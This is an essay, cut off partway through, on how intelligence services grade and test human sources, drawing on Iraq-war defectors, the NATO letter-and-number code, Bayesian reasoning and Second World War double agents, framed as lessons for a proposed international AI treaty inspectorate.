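# How intelligence services judge human sources, and which methods an international AI inspectorate could use

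## What has to be judged when someone reports a secret

Human intelligence is information supplied by people, known as sources, rather than gathered from satellites, intercepted messages or published records. Police forces call their sources informants, and intelligence services call the sources they run assets or agents. A source usually describes something that somebody else is hiding, so the recipient can seldom check it directly and has to decide on other grounds how far to believe the account. Intelligence services, courts and weapons inspectors have each developed methods for doing this, and official inquiries and researchers have tested some of them.

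An international AI inspectorate would face the same decision when insiders and governments sent it tips. This proposed body would check whether states and companies keep to an agreement on AI. In an intelligence service, officers called handlers find sources, question them and look after them. The inspectorate would have no handlers of its own because it would not recruit agents.

### An engineer with a story

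In December 2001 an Iraqi civil engineer, Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, told The New York Times that he had worked on secret weapons facilities in Iraq. The Iraqi National Congress, the main exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, arranged the interview. According to Domowitz's summary for the US State Department, *Iraqi Defector Describes Iraq's Hidden Weapons Sites to NY Times* (2001), al-Haideri described building and repair work at nuclear, chemical and biological sites in underground wells, in private villas and beneath a Baghdad hospital. The Independent put the number of places at 20. UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq three years earlier, and nobody could visit the sites to check.

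Charles Duelfer, former deputy chairman of the UN inspection panel, found his account consistent with other reports from Iraq. The panel's former head called it "plausible" and noted that inspectors had already known of or suspected several of the places. But Domowitz also recorded a warning from American officials that many defectors "embellish" to win a safe haven.

Ahmad Chalabi, the exile group's leader, later told The Washington Times (2003) that al-Haideri had met US intelligence officers in Bangkok on 17 December 2001, and that the CIA liked him so much it took him into its relocation programme. But *John Hannah*, in The American Conservative, relays Knight Ridder newspaper reports that al-Haideri showed deception on a CIA lie-detector test three days before the article came out. The White House still used his claim in a background paper in September 2002. When he went back to Iraq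 with American inspectors in January 2004, he could not identify any illicit sites.

Nearly everything in his favour in December 2001 came from his story's resemblance to what inspectors already suspected. An honest engineer might well tell such a story, but so might someone who had merely learned of those suspicions, which were hardly secret by then.

### The reporting chain

Decision-makers rarely hear a source speak. The source talks to a handler, who writes a report. An analyst reads that report alongside others, and an official or minister reads the analyst's assessment. Lord Butler led the British government's review of its pre-war intelligence on Iraq. His list of checks in *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (Butler, 2004) begins with whether everyone along the chain has quoted the informant properly, before any check on whether the informant is lying.

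A source's story can be distorted before a handler hears it. Rampton describes an article by the reporter Jim Dwyer about Muhammad al-Zubaidi, a former field leader of the Iraqi National Congress who kept handwritten diaries in 2001 and 2002. According to the diaries, defectors spoke precisely about subjects such as missile stocks but did not at first make the most provocative claims about weapons production. Al-Zubaidi said that senior figures in the group coached them. If so, the stories had grown before any American officer recorded them, though al-Zubaidi is also a human source and his account needs the same caution.

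The handler chooses the questions, often works through an interpreter, and decides what to write down, so a source's pause or "I suppose" can be lost. The risk of losing such details grows when a foreign service runs the source and passes on only its own summary. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005) draws on interviews with five senior German intelligence officials about the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whose reports the United States used in its case for war. The officials said he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. Butler judged that if British intelligence had had direct access to him from 2000, and so correct reporting, the main evidence that Iraq held freshly produced biological agent would not have existed. A source may also pass on what a sub-source told them. The Acronym Institute's commentary on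 Butler describes two reports that Britain's Secret Intelligence Service withdrew in July 2003 after the sub-source denied having provided the information.

Analysts can also add to what a source said. A 2006 report by the US Senate's intelligence committee describes "Source One", who was among the most productive sources to come through the Iraqi exile group, with more than 250 intelligence reports to his name. *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019), which interprets the Senate report in the exiles' favour, stresses that Source One offered some guesses about weapons-related facilities and told his debriefers he was unsure of them. Analysts' extrapolations from those guesses then circulated as if he had stated them. *Iran/Iraq 'Defectors' and Disinformation* (Parry, 2012) reads the same document with much less sympathy. According to Parry, an intelligence memorandum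 of July 2002 rated the information "highly credible", and only the State Department's analysts objected that Source One was making unfounded assumptions. In February 2004 officers took him to the spot he had reported as a suspected nuclear facility. He did not recognise it, insisted he had never been there and wanted to check a map. The two readings are partly compatible, because Source One could have guessed in good faith and others could have passed on his guesses without saying that they were guesses.

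Warnings about a source can get lost, just as hesitations can. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, issued a notice that "Source Two" was a fabricator, but it did not recall his reports. By that summer analysts were using the reports again, and the material went into the national estimate of October 2002 and the US Secretary of State's speech to the UN in February 2003. A CIA analyst who had worked on the speech told the Senate committee that "we lost the thread of concern", as quoted by Parry.

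In the last step, the analyst's assessment goes to decision-makers or the public. Butler found that the British government's published dossier of September 2002 left out warnings, which ministers had seen in the original assessments, that the evidence was thin. The dossier also included a report that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes, without saying which weapons. The figure would have been unremarkable for battlefield munitions but startling for ballistic missiles, which some newspapers took it to cover. In the United States, the covering letter to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) listed the main causes of failure, including that the agencies had not made clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

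### Four ways a report can be wrong

A source may sincerely believe a false report because they misread what they saw or remember it badly. Butler's checks include whether the informant has the right knowledge to understand what they claim to be reporting. For example, a builder can describe a sealed underground room accurately but be wrong about what it is for.

Embellishment means adding false details to a true story, to please a handler or to seem worth protecting. It is hard to detect because much of the story can be confirmed. For example, the person may really have worked at the ministry they named, and the building may be where they said it was.

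A fabricated report has little or no such core. "Source Eighteen", who came forward in early 2003 claiming a background in nuclear engineering, could not discuss advanced mathematics or physics and described kinds of reactor that do not exist. When a question flustered him, he went to the bathroom and came back with a new recollection, and once he seemed to be reading notes. His debriefers recognized at once that he was fabricating and issued no reports. He was easy to catch because he claimed an expertise that any specialist could test in an afternoon. A questioner has far less to test when a fabricator claims only to have driven a lorry.

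A source is under hostile control when an opposing service decides what the source says. The source may know this, as a double agent does, or may be an honest person who is being fed false material. In the second case, a test of sincerity will find nothing wrong. The controlling service can also build trust by supplying plenty of true information before the false item. According to a Senate statement in the Congressional Record (2006), US agencies repeatedly warned that hostile intelligence services had penetrated the Iraqi National Congress and that the group would push its own agenda. Those warnings were about the organisation and do not establish that anyone controlled a particular source.

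Investigators can struggle to tell a mistake from a lie even when they have access to the files, because the difference depends on what the source believed. Orton quotes a passage of the Senate report that found "no indication" of intentional falsehood by sources tied to the exile group, a finding that is hard to reconcile with Source Eighteen. Parry reads the same report as concluding that the group fed the agencies false information.

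### First-hand knowledge, hearsay and opinion

"Source Four", an Iraqi captain who handled supplies for trainees at Salman Pak, a camp near Baghdad, reported first-hand knowledge. He said that while he was there, from October 1994 to May 1995, he had seen about 75 Arabs from outside Iraq in training and had watched Iraqi paramilitaries practise hijackings on a parked Boeing 707. "Source Eight" passed on hearsay from a sub-source that Iraqi officers had armed Islamist militants in Kuwait. The value of that report depends on a person whom the handler has never met. Source One was describing other people's opinion when he said many Iraqis believed that Saddam Hussein had a deal with Osama bin Laden.

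The three are easily confused. Source Four had no information connecting the hijacking practice with the attacks of 11 September 2001, so anyone who connected them was adding an opinion to an observation. A label can also make a source seem further from the events than he was. The CIA wrote in one paper that Source Four "apparently did not have first-hand access", but later explained to the Senate that it had meant only that he did not do the training himself.

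Hearsay also makes fabricators harder to detect. After the invasion of Iraq, the Defense Intelligence Agency learned that ordinary Iraqis considered it common knowledge that foreign terrorists trained at Salman Pak. Anyone could repeat this story, with details, and find others who agreed.

### The person and the claim

A source who seems credible can still give a bad report. "Source Five" claimed access to Saddam Hussein's inner circle. His account of where he had lived and how he had escaped checked out, the telephone numbers he gave were accurate, and he passed a polygraph. He also said that bin Laden had come to Baghdad and met Saddam. Orton, who is generally well disposed towards these sources, concludes that Source Five was probably mistaken or lying about this meeting.

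An unreliable source can also give accurate information. Chris Hedges, who reported on the defectors for The New York Times, thought Chalabi was corrupt and unreliable, but Parry quotes him as saying this didn't mean everything Chalabi said was wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency later found that information from Chalabi's exile group on Iraq's internal security forces was largely accurate.

Source reliability and information credibility have to be judged separately. Source reliability concerns the person, mainly their access and past reporting. Information credibility concerns the one report, whoever supplied it. If the two were combined into a single score, readers couldn't tell whether a middling score meant a trusted person with an unlikely story or a doubtful person with a likely one. Since the Second World War, services have often recorded the two separately, as a letter and a number.

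### When two reports count as one

Corroboration is support from evidence with a separate origin. Source Four appeared to corroborate the account by "Source Three" of foreigners training at Salman Pak, but Source Three had given the debriefers Source Four's address and telephone number and told them that Source Four would confirm the story. The referral does not prove collusion, since a man who really knew the camp would know others who had served there, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

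Al-Haideri's claim is a simple example of the problem. In late 2002 a reader could have found it in The New York Times, in The Independent, on a State Department website and in a White House paper, but all four were relying on al-Haideri. Reports can also share an origin in less obvious ways, as when sources repeat the same rumour or one person has coached several defectors. The useful test is whether the thing that might have made one report false would also have made the other false.

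### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, puts a number on all this. It is simplest with odds. A 5 per cent chance is odds of 1:19, one chance for the claim against nineteen. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of this report if the claim is false)

Suppose that before anyone comes forward, there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has a hidden facility. Suppose also that this source would report one 60 per cent of the time if it existed and 10 per cent of the time if it did not. A report is then six times as likely if the facility exists, so it raises the odds from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 24 per cent. In 1,000 such cases, the 50 with a real facility produce 30 true reports and the other 950 produce 95 false ones, so 30 of the 125 reports are true.

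A second, independent report of equal strength multiplies the odds by 6 again, to 36:19, or 65 per cent. A repeat from the same origin would turn up whether or not the facility existed, so its ratio is 1 and the figure stays at 24 per cent. An analyst who mistakes the repeat for a second witness will be 41 points too confident. Most real pairs of reports fall between these two cases. Suppose a second source has heard the same rumours and, given the first report, would agree 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 80 per cent if it were false. That source's agreement raises the chance only to about 26 per cent.

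A high chance of hearing the report even when the claim is false does the most to weaken it as evidence. If asylum or money goes to people with alarming stories, that chance might be 30 per cent instead of 10, and the first report then raises the probability of the claim from 5 per cent to less than 10. The main point in al-Haideri's favour was that his story fitted existing suspicions, but that does little to raise the ratio if a liar would take care to fit them too. Butler nevertheless rejected the view that single-source intelligence is always suspect, and the arithmetic supports this, since one report with a ratio of 20 outweighs two independent reports with a ratio of 4 each.

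A low probability doesn't settle what to do, either. A 24 per cent chance may be ample reason to send inspectors but a very poor reason to start a war. Butler thought the British government was right to take precautions against Iraqi plague weapons in 1990 and 1991, even though it had only a few reports and they gave grounds for scepticism. He was more critical of the later official assessments, which kept mentioning plague until March 2003 and moved between "possibly" and "probably". Little new intelligence on plague had come in over those twelve years, and most of it was historical or unconvincing.

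## The letter-and-number grade, from the Second World War to the experiments of 2025

A fixed scale of grades should limit drift like that in the British assessments of Iraqi plague weapons. Armed forces had used one since the Second World War, when the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it. The US Army was using it by 1951 (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*), and NATO later added it to its joint intelligence doctrine. It is still called the Admiralty Code, or NATO system.

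An officer who receives a report gives it a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The officer must judge the two independently. The report and both grades then go to an analyst, who usually had no part in choosing the grades.

### The wording of the two scales

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives the labels from the US Army's 1971 field manual, which NATO also used.

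| Grades | Meaning of the letter (reliability of the source) | Meaning of the number (accuracy of the information) |
|---|---|---|
| A and 1 | Completely reliable | Confirmed by other sources |
| B and 2 | Usually reliable | Probably true |
| C and 3 | Fairly reliable | Possibly true |
| D and 4 | Not usually reliable | Doubtfully true |
| E and 5 | Unreliable | Improbable |
| F and 6 | Reliability cannot be judged | Truth cannot be judged |

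The Army used "accuracy" to mean the probability that the reported fact was true, given everything else known, rather than how faithfully somebody had written the report down.

A NATO standard of 2003 defined when each grade applies, and *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay that criticises the code using probability theory, goes through the definitions. An A source is "tried and trusted", an E source has let the service down before, and an F source is one nobody has used. An officer may give a 1 only when certain that the information comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject. If the officer cannot guarantee that independence but earlier reports make the information likely to be true, it gets a 2. Grades 3 to 5 depend on how well the report fits what the service already believes, with a 5 for one that contradicts earlier information or differs sharply from the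 target's known behaviour. A report with no precedent gets a 6.

National versions differ in small ways that can matter. NATO's 2016 edition labels the top number "completely credible", with no mention of other sources. A US Army manual, whose tables appear in the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence source and information reliability*, uses "confirmed by independent sources" instead. The same manual describes both C and D sources as having provided valid information in the past. The only difference is that a C source raises "doubts" and a D source "significant doubts", so two officers could easily disagree about which grade applies. French intelligence grades "quality" and "content", which are close but not identical to reliability and credibility.

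Police forces changed the scheme more. British forces long used a "5x5x5" form, with five grades for the source, five for the information and five codes for who may see it. Its successor, the "3x5x2", cuts the source grades to reliable, untested and not reliable. It grades the information largely by whether the source knows it directly, indirectly but with corroboration, or indirectly without corroboration. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has a similar four-by-four version. These police scales record something about the source's access to the information, which the military number leaves out, and an officer can fill in much of the form without guessing whether the information is true.

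### Grading three reports

Suppose that a clerk in a harbour office has reported to a naval service for three years and has been right most of the time, which earns the clerk a B. The clerk now says that a tanker will sail on Friday. A dockworker said the same last week, but both could have read it on the same noticeboard, so the officer grading the report cannot be sure that the two accounts are independent. Similar tankers have usually sailed on Fridays, though, so the officer gives the information a 2 and sends the report out as B2.

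A man who has twice sold the service invented stories also says that the tanker will sail on Friday. His record earns him an E. But the service has intercepted a radio message in which the ship's captain names the same day, and the man had no way of hearing it. The information therefore gets a 1, and his report is graded E1. Anyone who went only by the letter would throw away a report that is very probably true.

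If an engineer whom nobody in the service has met walks into an embassy and describes a kind of sea mine that the service has never heard of, an officer who follows the 2003 rules must grade the report F6, however sober and detailed it is. The letter is F because the engineer has no record. The number is 6 because the service has no earlier reporting on such a mine and no pattern of behaviour to compare it with. If the engineer had described weapons that the service already suspected, as al-Haideri did in 2001, the officer could have given the report an F3 or perhaps an F2.

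### Faults in the scales

The old label for a grade of 1 used the word "confirmed", which confuses truth with corroboration. Samet asked what an officer should do when a few sources confirm each other by reporting the same highly improbable thing. An officer who took the label literally would give their reports the top grade for truth, but could never give it to a true report from a single witness. NATO's newer label drops the word, but Kelly and colleagues still describe confirmation by independent sources as a key factor in choosing the grade.

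*From Unreliable Sources* finds a deeper problem in the 2003 definitions, which put two different quantities on one scale. At the top, the officer counts independent witnesses, who are new evidence, but from 3 downwards the officer judges how likely the claim looked before the report arrived. Combining the two penalises warnings of change. The essay mentions that Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned of Egypt's plan to attack in 1973. An officer convinced that Egypt would not attack could have marked those warnings 4 or 5 while following the rules.

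Another problem is that F and 6, which mean that the officer has no grade to give, are at the bottom of their columns, just below "unreliable" and "improbable", where a reader expects the worst grade. Samet also thought that they gave analysts an easy way to avoid a difficult evaluation.

The code also has no rule for combining the letter and the number. A source rated B might, for example, report an event 75 per cent of the time if it were real and 25 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, a report from this source would raise the service's estimate of the event's probability from 50 per cent to 75 per cent, or from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent. A reader therefore needs the starting probability, and the number scale is a crude guide to it, because "improbable" covers a claim with one chance in five as well as a claim with one in a thousand. *From Unreliable Sources*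 treats the letter and the number as rough versions of the two quantities in Bayes' rule and criticises the code for listing them without multiplying them. It also cites a criticism by Capet and Revault d'Allonnes that a reader cannot tell how a B3 should compare with a C2.

I think the essay's mapping slightly overstates what the code measures, because the letter rates a source's past accuracy, not how often the source would make this particular report if it were false.

 

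The letter is also a flawed measure of a source's reliability. A hostile service can earn its agent a good letter by supplying true reports to build trust. Most sources report too seldom to give a meaningful success rate, and a person who is excellent on troop movements may be unreliable on politics. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, also object that the NATO standard does not separate first-hand from second-hand sources. If a source accurately passes on 90 per cent of what they hear, but heard it from somebody who is right half the time, the information is only 45 per cent reliable. The officer can enter only one letter, so has to decide which person's reliability to record.

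### How officers assign the grades

The first good evidence of how the grades were used in practice came from a US Army field exercise, which Baker, McKendry and Mace described in 1968. According to Samet, fewer than half of the reports in the exercise carried grades. Of the graded reports, 87 per cent had a letter and number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 74 per cent were B2.

Some of this bunching is expected, because good sources tend to bring good information. But three-quarters of reports probably didn't deserve the same grade. Irwin and Mandel suggest that B2 is an "accountability sweet spot" because it presents the information as valuable without making the officer look overconfident or gullible.

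In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school on the letter for reliability about one time in seven, and on the number for accuracy nearly half the time. A flow diagram that broke the decision into simple questions did not help. Judged against the instructors' answers, the number seems harder to assign than the letter.

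That may be why officers rely on the letter when they choose the number. Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978), in *The structure of combat intelligence ratings*, studied how the two ratings relate, and Kelly and colleagues cite the work as evidence that people use source reliability as a cue for information credibility, but not the reverse. An officer who knows nothing else about a claim can defend doing this, because the source's past accuracy is then the best estimate of the report's accuracy. But it misleads an analyst who reads the B and the 2 as separate findings, because the officer has recorded a single judgement twice.

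### How readers interpret them

Samet tested 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished a career course for military intelligence officers. Of the 37, 21 had used the grades before, for a median of about a year. The captains repeated the main tasks two weeks later, with the relevant pages of the field manual to hand. Another 12 attended both sessions, but Samet excluded them because some of their answers were incoherent.

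In one task the captains imagined that the enemy was certain to attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and another camp Y, and the captains saw only the reports' grades. In each of 100 such pairs, one report had the better letter and the other the better number, as in A3 against C1. The captains followed the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. Only one captain mostly followed the letter in both sessions.

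In another task they estimated the probability of an attack for each grade from A1 to E5. One step down the number scale lowered their estimates by about 15 percentage points, and one step down the letter scale by about 7. On average they gave an E1 report about a 75 per cent chance of being true and an A5 report about 38 per cent.

The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations. The average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed much less on what probability a grade meant. One captain took "fairly reliable" to mean 40 per cent and another took it to mean 80 per cent, and the answers for "possibly true" had the same spread.

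Kelly and colleagues also report that about a third of cases in these data are ambiguous or inconsistent when the camp choices are compared with the probabilities. A captain might, for instance, choose the camp with the A3 report but give C1 the higher probability. Samet stressed that individuals were fairly consistent. Both can be right, because a person can repeat the same answers a fortnight later and still apply a different standard when the question changes.

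The captains also had to guess a grade that a computer fault had supposedly erased. Ten of them followed the manual exactly and treated every possible grade as equally likely. The other 27 expected the letter and number to match, much as they had in the field exercise. Placing F below E led them to treat a source whose reliability could not be judged as a bad one. Given only an F, they put the chance that the information was graded "improbable" at 21 per cent, and the chance that it was graded "probably true" at 11 per cent.

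The captains also seem to have counted some evidence twice. On average, they gave a report marked only B a 73 per cent chance of being true, a report marked only 2 a 79 per cent chance, and a report marked B2 an 81 per cent chance. They also thought a report marked E5 was less likely to be true than one marked only E or only 5. This is a sensible way to combine two independent pieces of evidence, but 24 of the 37 captains said in the closing questionnaire that they could not truly judge reliability and accuracy separately.

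### The experiments of 2023 and 2025

Kelly and colleagues studied the same question with larger samples. Their first experiment had 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and their second had 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. About 62 per cent of the analysts already knew the scales, against 13 per cent of the public. Participants saw codes with no report attached. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Everyone rated A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus two codes in between.

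Better letters and better numbers both raised every rating, by similar amounts overall. The letter had its largest effect on trustworthiness and the number on accuracy. A good number raised ratings more when the source was reliable, so people seem to give a claim's good number less weight when they distrust the source.

A report graded A5 is an improbable story from a trusted source, while one graded E1 is a credible story from an unreliable source. Analysts rated E1 as slightly more accurate and A5 as more trustworthy, even though they were rating the trustworthiness of the information, not the source. They showed no clear preference for using one over the other. Members of the public also rated A5 as more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings for the two did not reliably differ. In both groups, people's willingness to use information depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was.

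This is far from the 37-point gap between E1 and A5 among the captains. Kelly and colleagues suggest that context may explain the difference, since the captains were judging a concrete event. The wording could also matter, because the captains' 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", which is a reason to believe even a known liar, while participants in 2025 saw "completely credible", which gives no such reason. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

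The 2025 work also revised a 2023 finding by Mandel, Irwin and colleagues that analysts judged codes more consistently when the letter and number agreed. Analysts had judged the same codes twice, and their answers shifted least when the two agreed, as in A1 or E5, and most when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. But this difference could have come from the way the 2023 study measured error. A1 and E5 also attract answers near the ends of the scale, and the measure tends to give lower error scores to pairs of answers there.

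Kelly and colleagues therefore used another measure, which normalises the gap between the two answers in two ways and keeps the larger result. It is mildly biased in the other direction and penalises extreme answers. On this measure, the analysts were most consistent on partly matching codes such as A3 and C1, and least consistent on A1 and E5. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data, the results changed in the same way. Average error was 0.20 for partly matching codes, 0.23 for clashing codes and 0.30 for matching ones, though only the difference between 0.20 and 0.30 was statistically significant.

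The new ranking may partly reflect its scoring rule. A fairer test compares C3 with A5 and E1, because answers for all three fall near the middle of the scale. C3, whose letter and number match, had an error of 0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, but only the difference from E1 was significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right. It is well established that people disagree over what each grade means, but still unclear whether clashing codes confuse them.

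### The case for keeping the code

Practitioners who defend the code mostly argue that the alternative is often no marking at all. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* gives the example of B2, from which an analyst knows before reading the report that the source has a strong record, that the information fits other reporting and that nobody has independently confirmed it. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source* observes that most people who work with public sources never separate the two judgements, so they merge them without noticing that they can differ. Pangea Research adds that an opinion of the source that turns into an opinion of the information "will feel like good judgment".

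The captains' close agreement on rankings gives this defence some support. So does an earlier study by Meeland and Rhyne (1967), in which people who collected, analysed and used intelligence ranked the codes in much the same way. A shared ranking is useful to an analyst who has many reports to read in little time. But the field exercise counts against the idea that a separate letter and number make officers judge the source and the information separately, because the officers there mostly gave matching letters and numbers. None of these experiments compared a group given graded reports with a group given the same reports without grades, so they didn't test the plausible claim that a crude code is better than none.

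### Proposed replacements

Samet wanted to replace both grades with one figure for the likelihood that the report was true. The service would still keep a record of each source's accuracy, perhaps with separate ratings for different subjects, and use it to work out the figure. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale, and 29 wanted it to include numbers. NATO's military analysts had argued for a numerical system in a 1970 letter, partly because numbers mean the same in every language. NATO nevertheless kept the letter-and-number grade in 2003 and 2016.

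Irwin and Mandel made a similar case in 2019, arguing that existing methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". They would replace the all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. Among other things, they recommend stating a numerical probability that the information is accurate. This would deal with the captains' disagreement over "possibly true", but a single figure would combine doubt about the source with doubt about the information, and an analyst needs to separate the two to decide what to check next.

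*From Unreliable Sources* puts more weight on independence than on grading individuals. Suppose an analyst asks a source for a seven-digit code, and the source has forgotten it and guesses. The guess is worthless on its own, but if a second source with no link to the first gives the same seven digits, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million. The analyst still has to rule out other explanations, such as both sources having recalled the number of a well-known taxi firm. Once that is done, two very poor sources have together produced something close to knowledge, which an analyst who looked only at their E grades would miss. Real reports are seldom this specific, and the method helps less with vague claims that many people might make.

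Other proposals keep two dimensions but describe the combinations better. In work from 2023 and 2024, Icard suggests a grid with three grades for the source (honest, imprecise or dishonest), three for the content (true, indeterminate or false), and a written description for each of the nine cells. Kelly and colleagues call for this grid to be tested against the existing code. Mandel and Irwin proposed in 2024 that several people grade the same information separately and that the service combine their grades, which should even out individual quirks.

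Any numerical system also needs a way to check its numbers. About 70 per cent of the reports that officers mark as 70 per cent likely should turn out to be true. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting people to meet that standard, but hoped that regular feedback would train them. A service can give such feedback only on reports that are eventually confirmed or disproved, which may take decades for well-kept secrets.

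## Testing sources against known facts: double agents and defectors, 1940 to 1990

A service that can't wait decades for a secret to come out can test a source now on something it can check. The simplest way is to ask a question whose answer the questioner already knows. British interrogators did this in the Second World War with people who claimed to have escaped from occupied Europe through France and Spain. An interrogator might ask a man about the ferry at a certain small river and who had rowed him across. If he had really come that way, he would say there was no ferry and he had walked over a bridge, but if he had learned the route from a German trainer, he might well describe the boat.

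A service can also test a source by setting a task and checking the result. German intelligence told its agents in Britain to visit particular factories and describe them, and it could compare some of their descriptions with air photographs. If a source predicts an event, such as the sailing of a convoy, the service can wait to see whether it happens. Analysts can also compare a source's reports with captured documents or with material from earlier sources of similar rank.

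These tests catch fabricators, who have to guess the answers, more easily than sources under hostile control, whose controllers can supply them.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a service thinks a new source is 80 per cent likely to be honest and 20 per cent likely to be working for an opponent. It asks a question that an honest source, who may forget things, would answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a well-prepared controlled source 80 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a correct answer is 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125. A correct answer therefore raises the odds that the source is honest from 4:1 to 4.5:1, or from 80 to about 82 per cent.

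Ten passes in a row would bring the figure to 93 per cent if they were independent. They rarely are, because an opponent who has prepared the source for the first question has probably done so for the other nine.

It is better to ask for something the opponent would hate to give away, such as the name of a spy who is still active. Perhaps only half of honest sources would know the name, but an opponent might let a controlled source reveal it only 5 per cent of the time.

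| Test | Honest source passes | Controlled source passes | Chance of honesty after a pass | Chance of honesty after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fact | 90% | 80% | 82% | 67% |
| Costly secret | 50% | 5% | 98% | 68% |

A failure changes the estimate by about the same amount in both rows, and the source is still twice as likely to be honest as not. The rows differ much more in how much a pass changes the estimate.

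Services find it hard to know what an opponent would refuse to give up. An opponent will see no harm in handing over a secret it believes it has already lost, and it may sacrifice something valuable for a big enough deception. A service can instead test the source on a fact that the opponent doesn't know the service has. A controlled source is likely to lie about that fact, because the opponent expects the lie to go undetected.

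### Double-Cross

MI5, Britain's security service, had facts of that sort about German spies. *OSS Double Agent Operations* (2014) recounts how British codebreakers, building on the work of Polish cryptologists, broke the German Enigma cipher. MI5's *Eddie Chapman* describes how this helped with one agent, a professional safe-breaker whom the Germans had trained in France and dropped by parachute into Cambridgeshire on 16 December 1942. Chapman gave himself up at once and told his interrogators about his training and his mission. They already knew from decoded messages that he was coming and that the Germans called him "Fritzchen". Neither Chapman nor the Germans knew that MI5 had this information, so his openness was stronger evidence of his honesty than it otherwise would have been.

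By MI5's count, the service turned 120 wartime German agents into double agents. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee, under the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, coordinated the false information these agents sent. The British could not always tell whose side an agent was on. According to *Double Agent Snow*, they repeatedly doubted the loyalty of the network's first member, and in 1941 they stopped using him and jailed him for the rest of the war. But they approved every message before it went to the enemy, so an agent could be useful even when they weren't sure he was loyal.

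The Germans tested their agents, and the British made sure the agents passed. If the Germans asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there and gathered only what a nervous spy could have seen. One agent had to answer questions about how his late grandmother's estate would be divided. MI5 could not have invented the answers, but the agent knew them and was cooperating with MI5. Such questions can prove a person's identity, but they don't show whom the person is working for.

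Chapman's task was to blow up the De Havilland aircraft factory at Hatfield. On the night of 29 January 1943, camouflage workers covered parts of the site with painted sheets and tarpaulins, scattered rubble, and set out wrecked transformers made of wood and papier-mâché. From the air it looked as if a bomb had gone off in the power plant. MI5 also planted a report of a factory explosion in the Daily Express. The Germans had a photograph and a newspaper report that appeared to confirm the sabotage, but the British had arranged both. Chapman later received the Iron Cross.

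The British often had their double agents report true facts that the Germans were about to learn anyway. Late in the war an agent code-named Tate reported on minefields, supposedly using information from a friend on a minelaying ship. Before the Germans knew that certain U-boats were lost, the British let Tate report that mines had sunk them, though they had sunk for other reasons. When the Red Cross passed on the names of captured survivors, Tate's friend looked well informed. Tate also reported many minefields that did not exist. After a U-boat struck a real mine in roughly the right area, the Germans closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their submarines.

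Agents could also mislead by combining details that were each true. During the V-2 attacks on London, the Germans knew when they had launched each rocket and wanted to know where it had landed. The agents reported real explosions in central London but gave them the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. A German officer who checked a report would have found real damage at the place given and a real rocket at the time given. The Germans concluded that their aim was good and shortened the range further. In the four weeks to 17 February 1945 the average point of impact moved east, away from the centre, by about two miles a week.

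The largest deception protected the Normandy landings of June 1944. Garbo, a Spaniard who reported to the Germans on behalf of a mostly imaginary network, described an army group, much of which did not exist, waiting in south-east England to attack near Calais. But the agents had also described the real divisions that went to Normandy, and German officers confirmed those reports when they captured prisoners. Five days after the landings, officials in Berlin noted that every recent report from Garbo's network had proved correct. For a fortnight, the Germans kept seven divisions near Calais that they might have sent to Normandy. The Allies also used false radio traffic and dummy landing craft, so the agents were only partly responsible.

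Here the German check had a likelihood ratio close to 1. An honest agent would have named the divisions in Normandy correctly, and so would a controlled one, because the Germans were bound to identify those divisions once the fighting began. The check did not test the important part of the report, which was about troops who had not yet appeared.

The double agents lost surprisingly little credibility when they failed tests against known facts. When they warned of an invasion of Norway and none came, the Germans could suppose that the Allies had changed their plans or had fooled an honest agent with a feint. The British once ran an agent badly on purpose, with blatant mistakes, so that the Germans would realize he was a double agent and form a wrong idea of British methods, but the Germans went on trusting him. German officers' careers depended on their agents' reputations, so they had little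 reason to notice the mistakes.

The Germans also lacked a second, independent set of spies in Britain to compare with the first. The British worried for years that a genuine German agent might be at work there, because one could have exposed the double agents. HistoryNet dates their confidence that no such agent existed to July 1942, and credits it above all to decoded German reports. Few services running double agents can expect to read the opponent's assessments of them.

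### Golitsyn and Nosenko

The success of Double-Cross gave Western officers good reason to fear that others might deceive them in the same way. In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a major in the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, defected in Helsinki. He warned the CIA that the KGB would send false defectors after him to discredit what he had said. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed him. Angleton had a personal reason to fear deception. CF2R's *In His Defector He Trusted* notes that he had been a close friend of Kim Philby, the British liaison officer in Washington, who turned out to be a Soviet spy.

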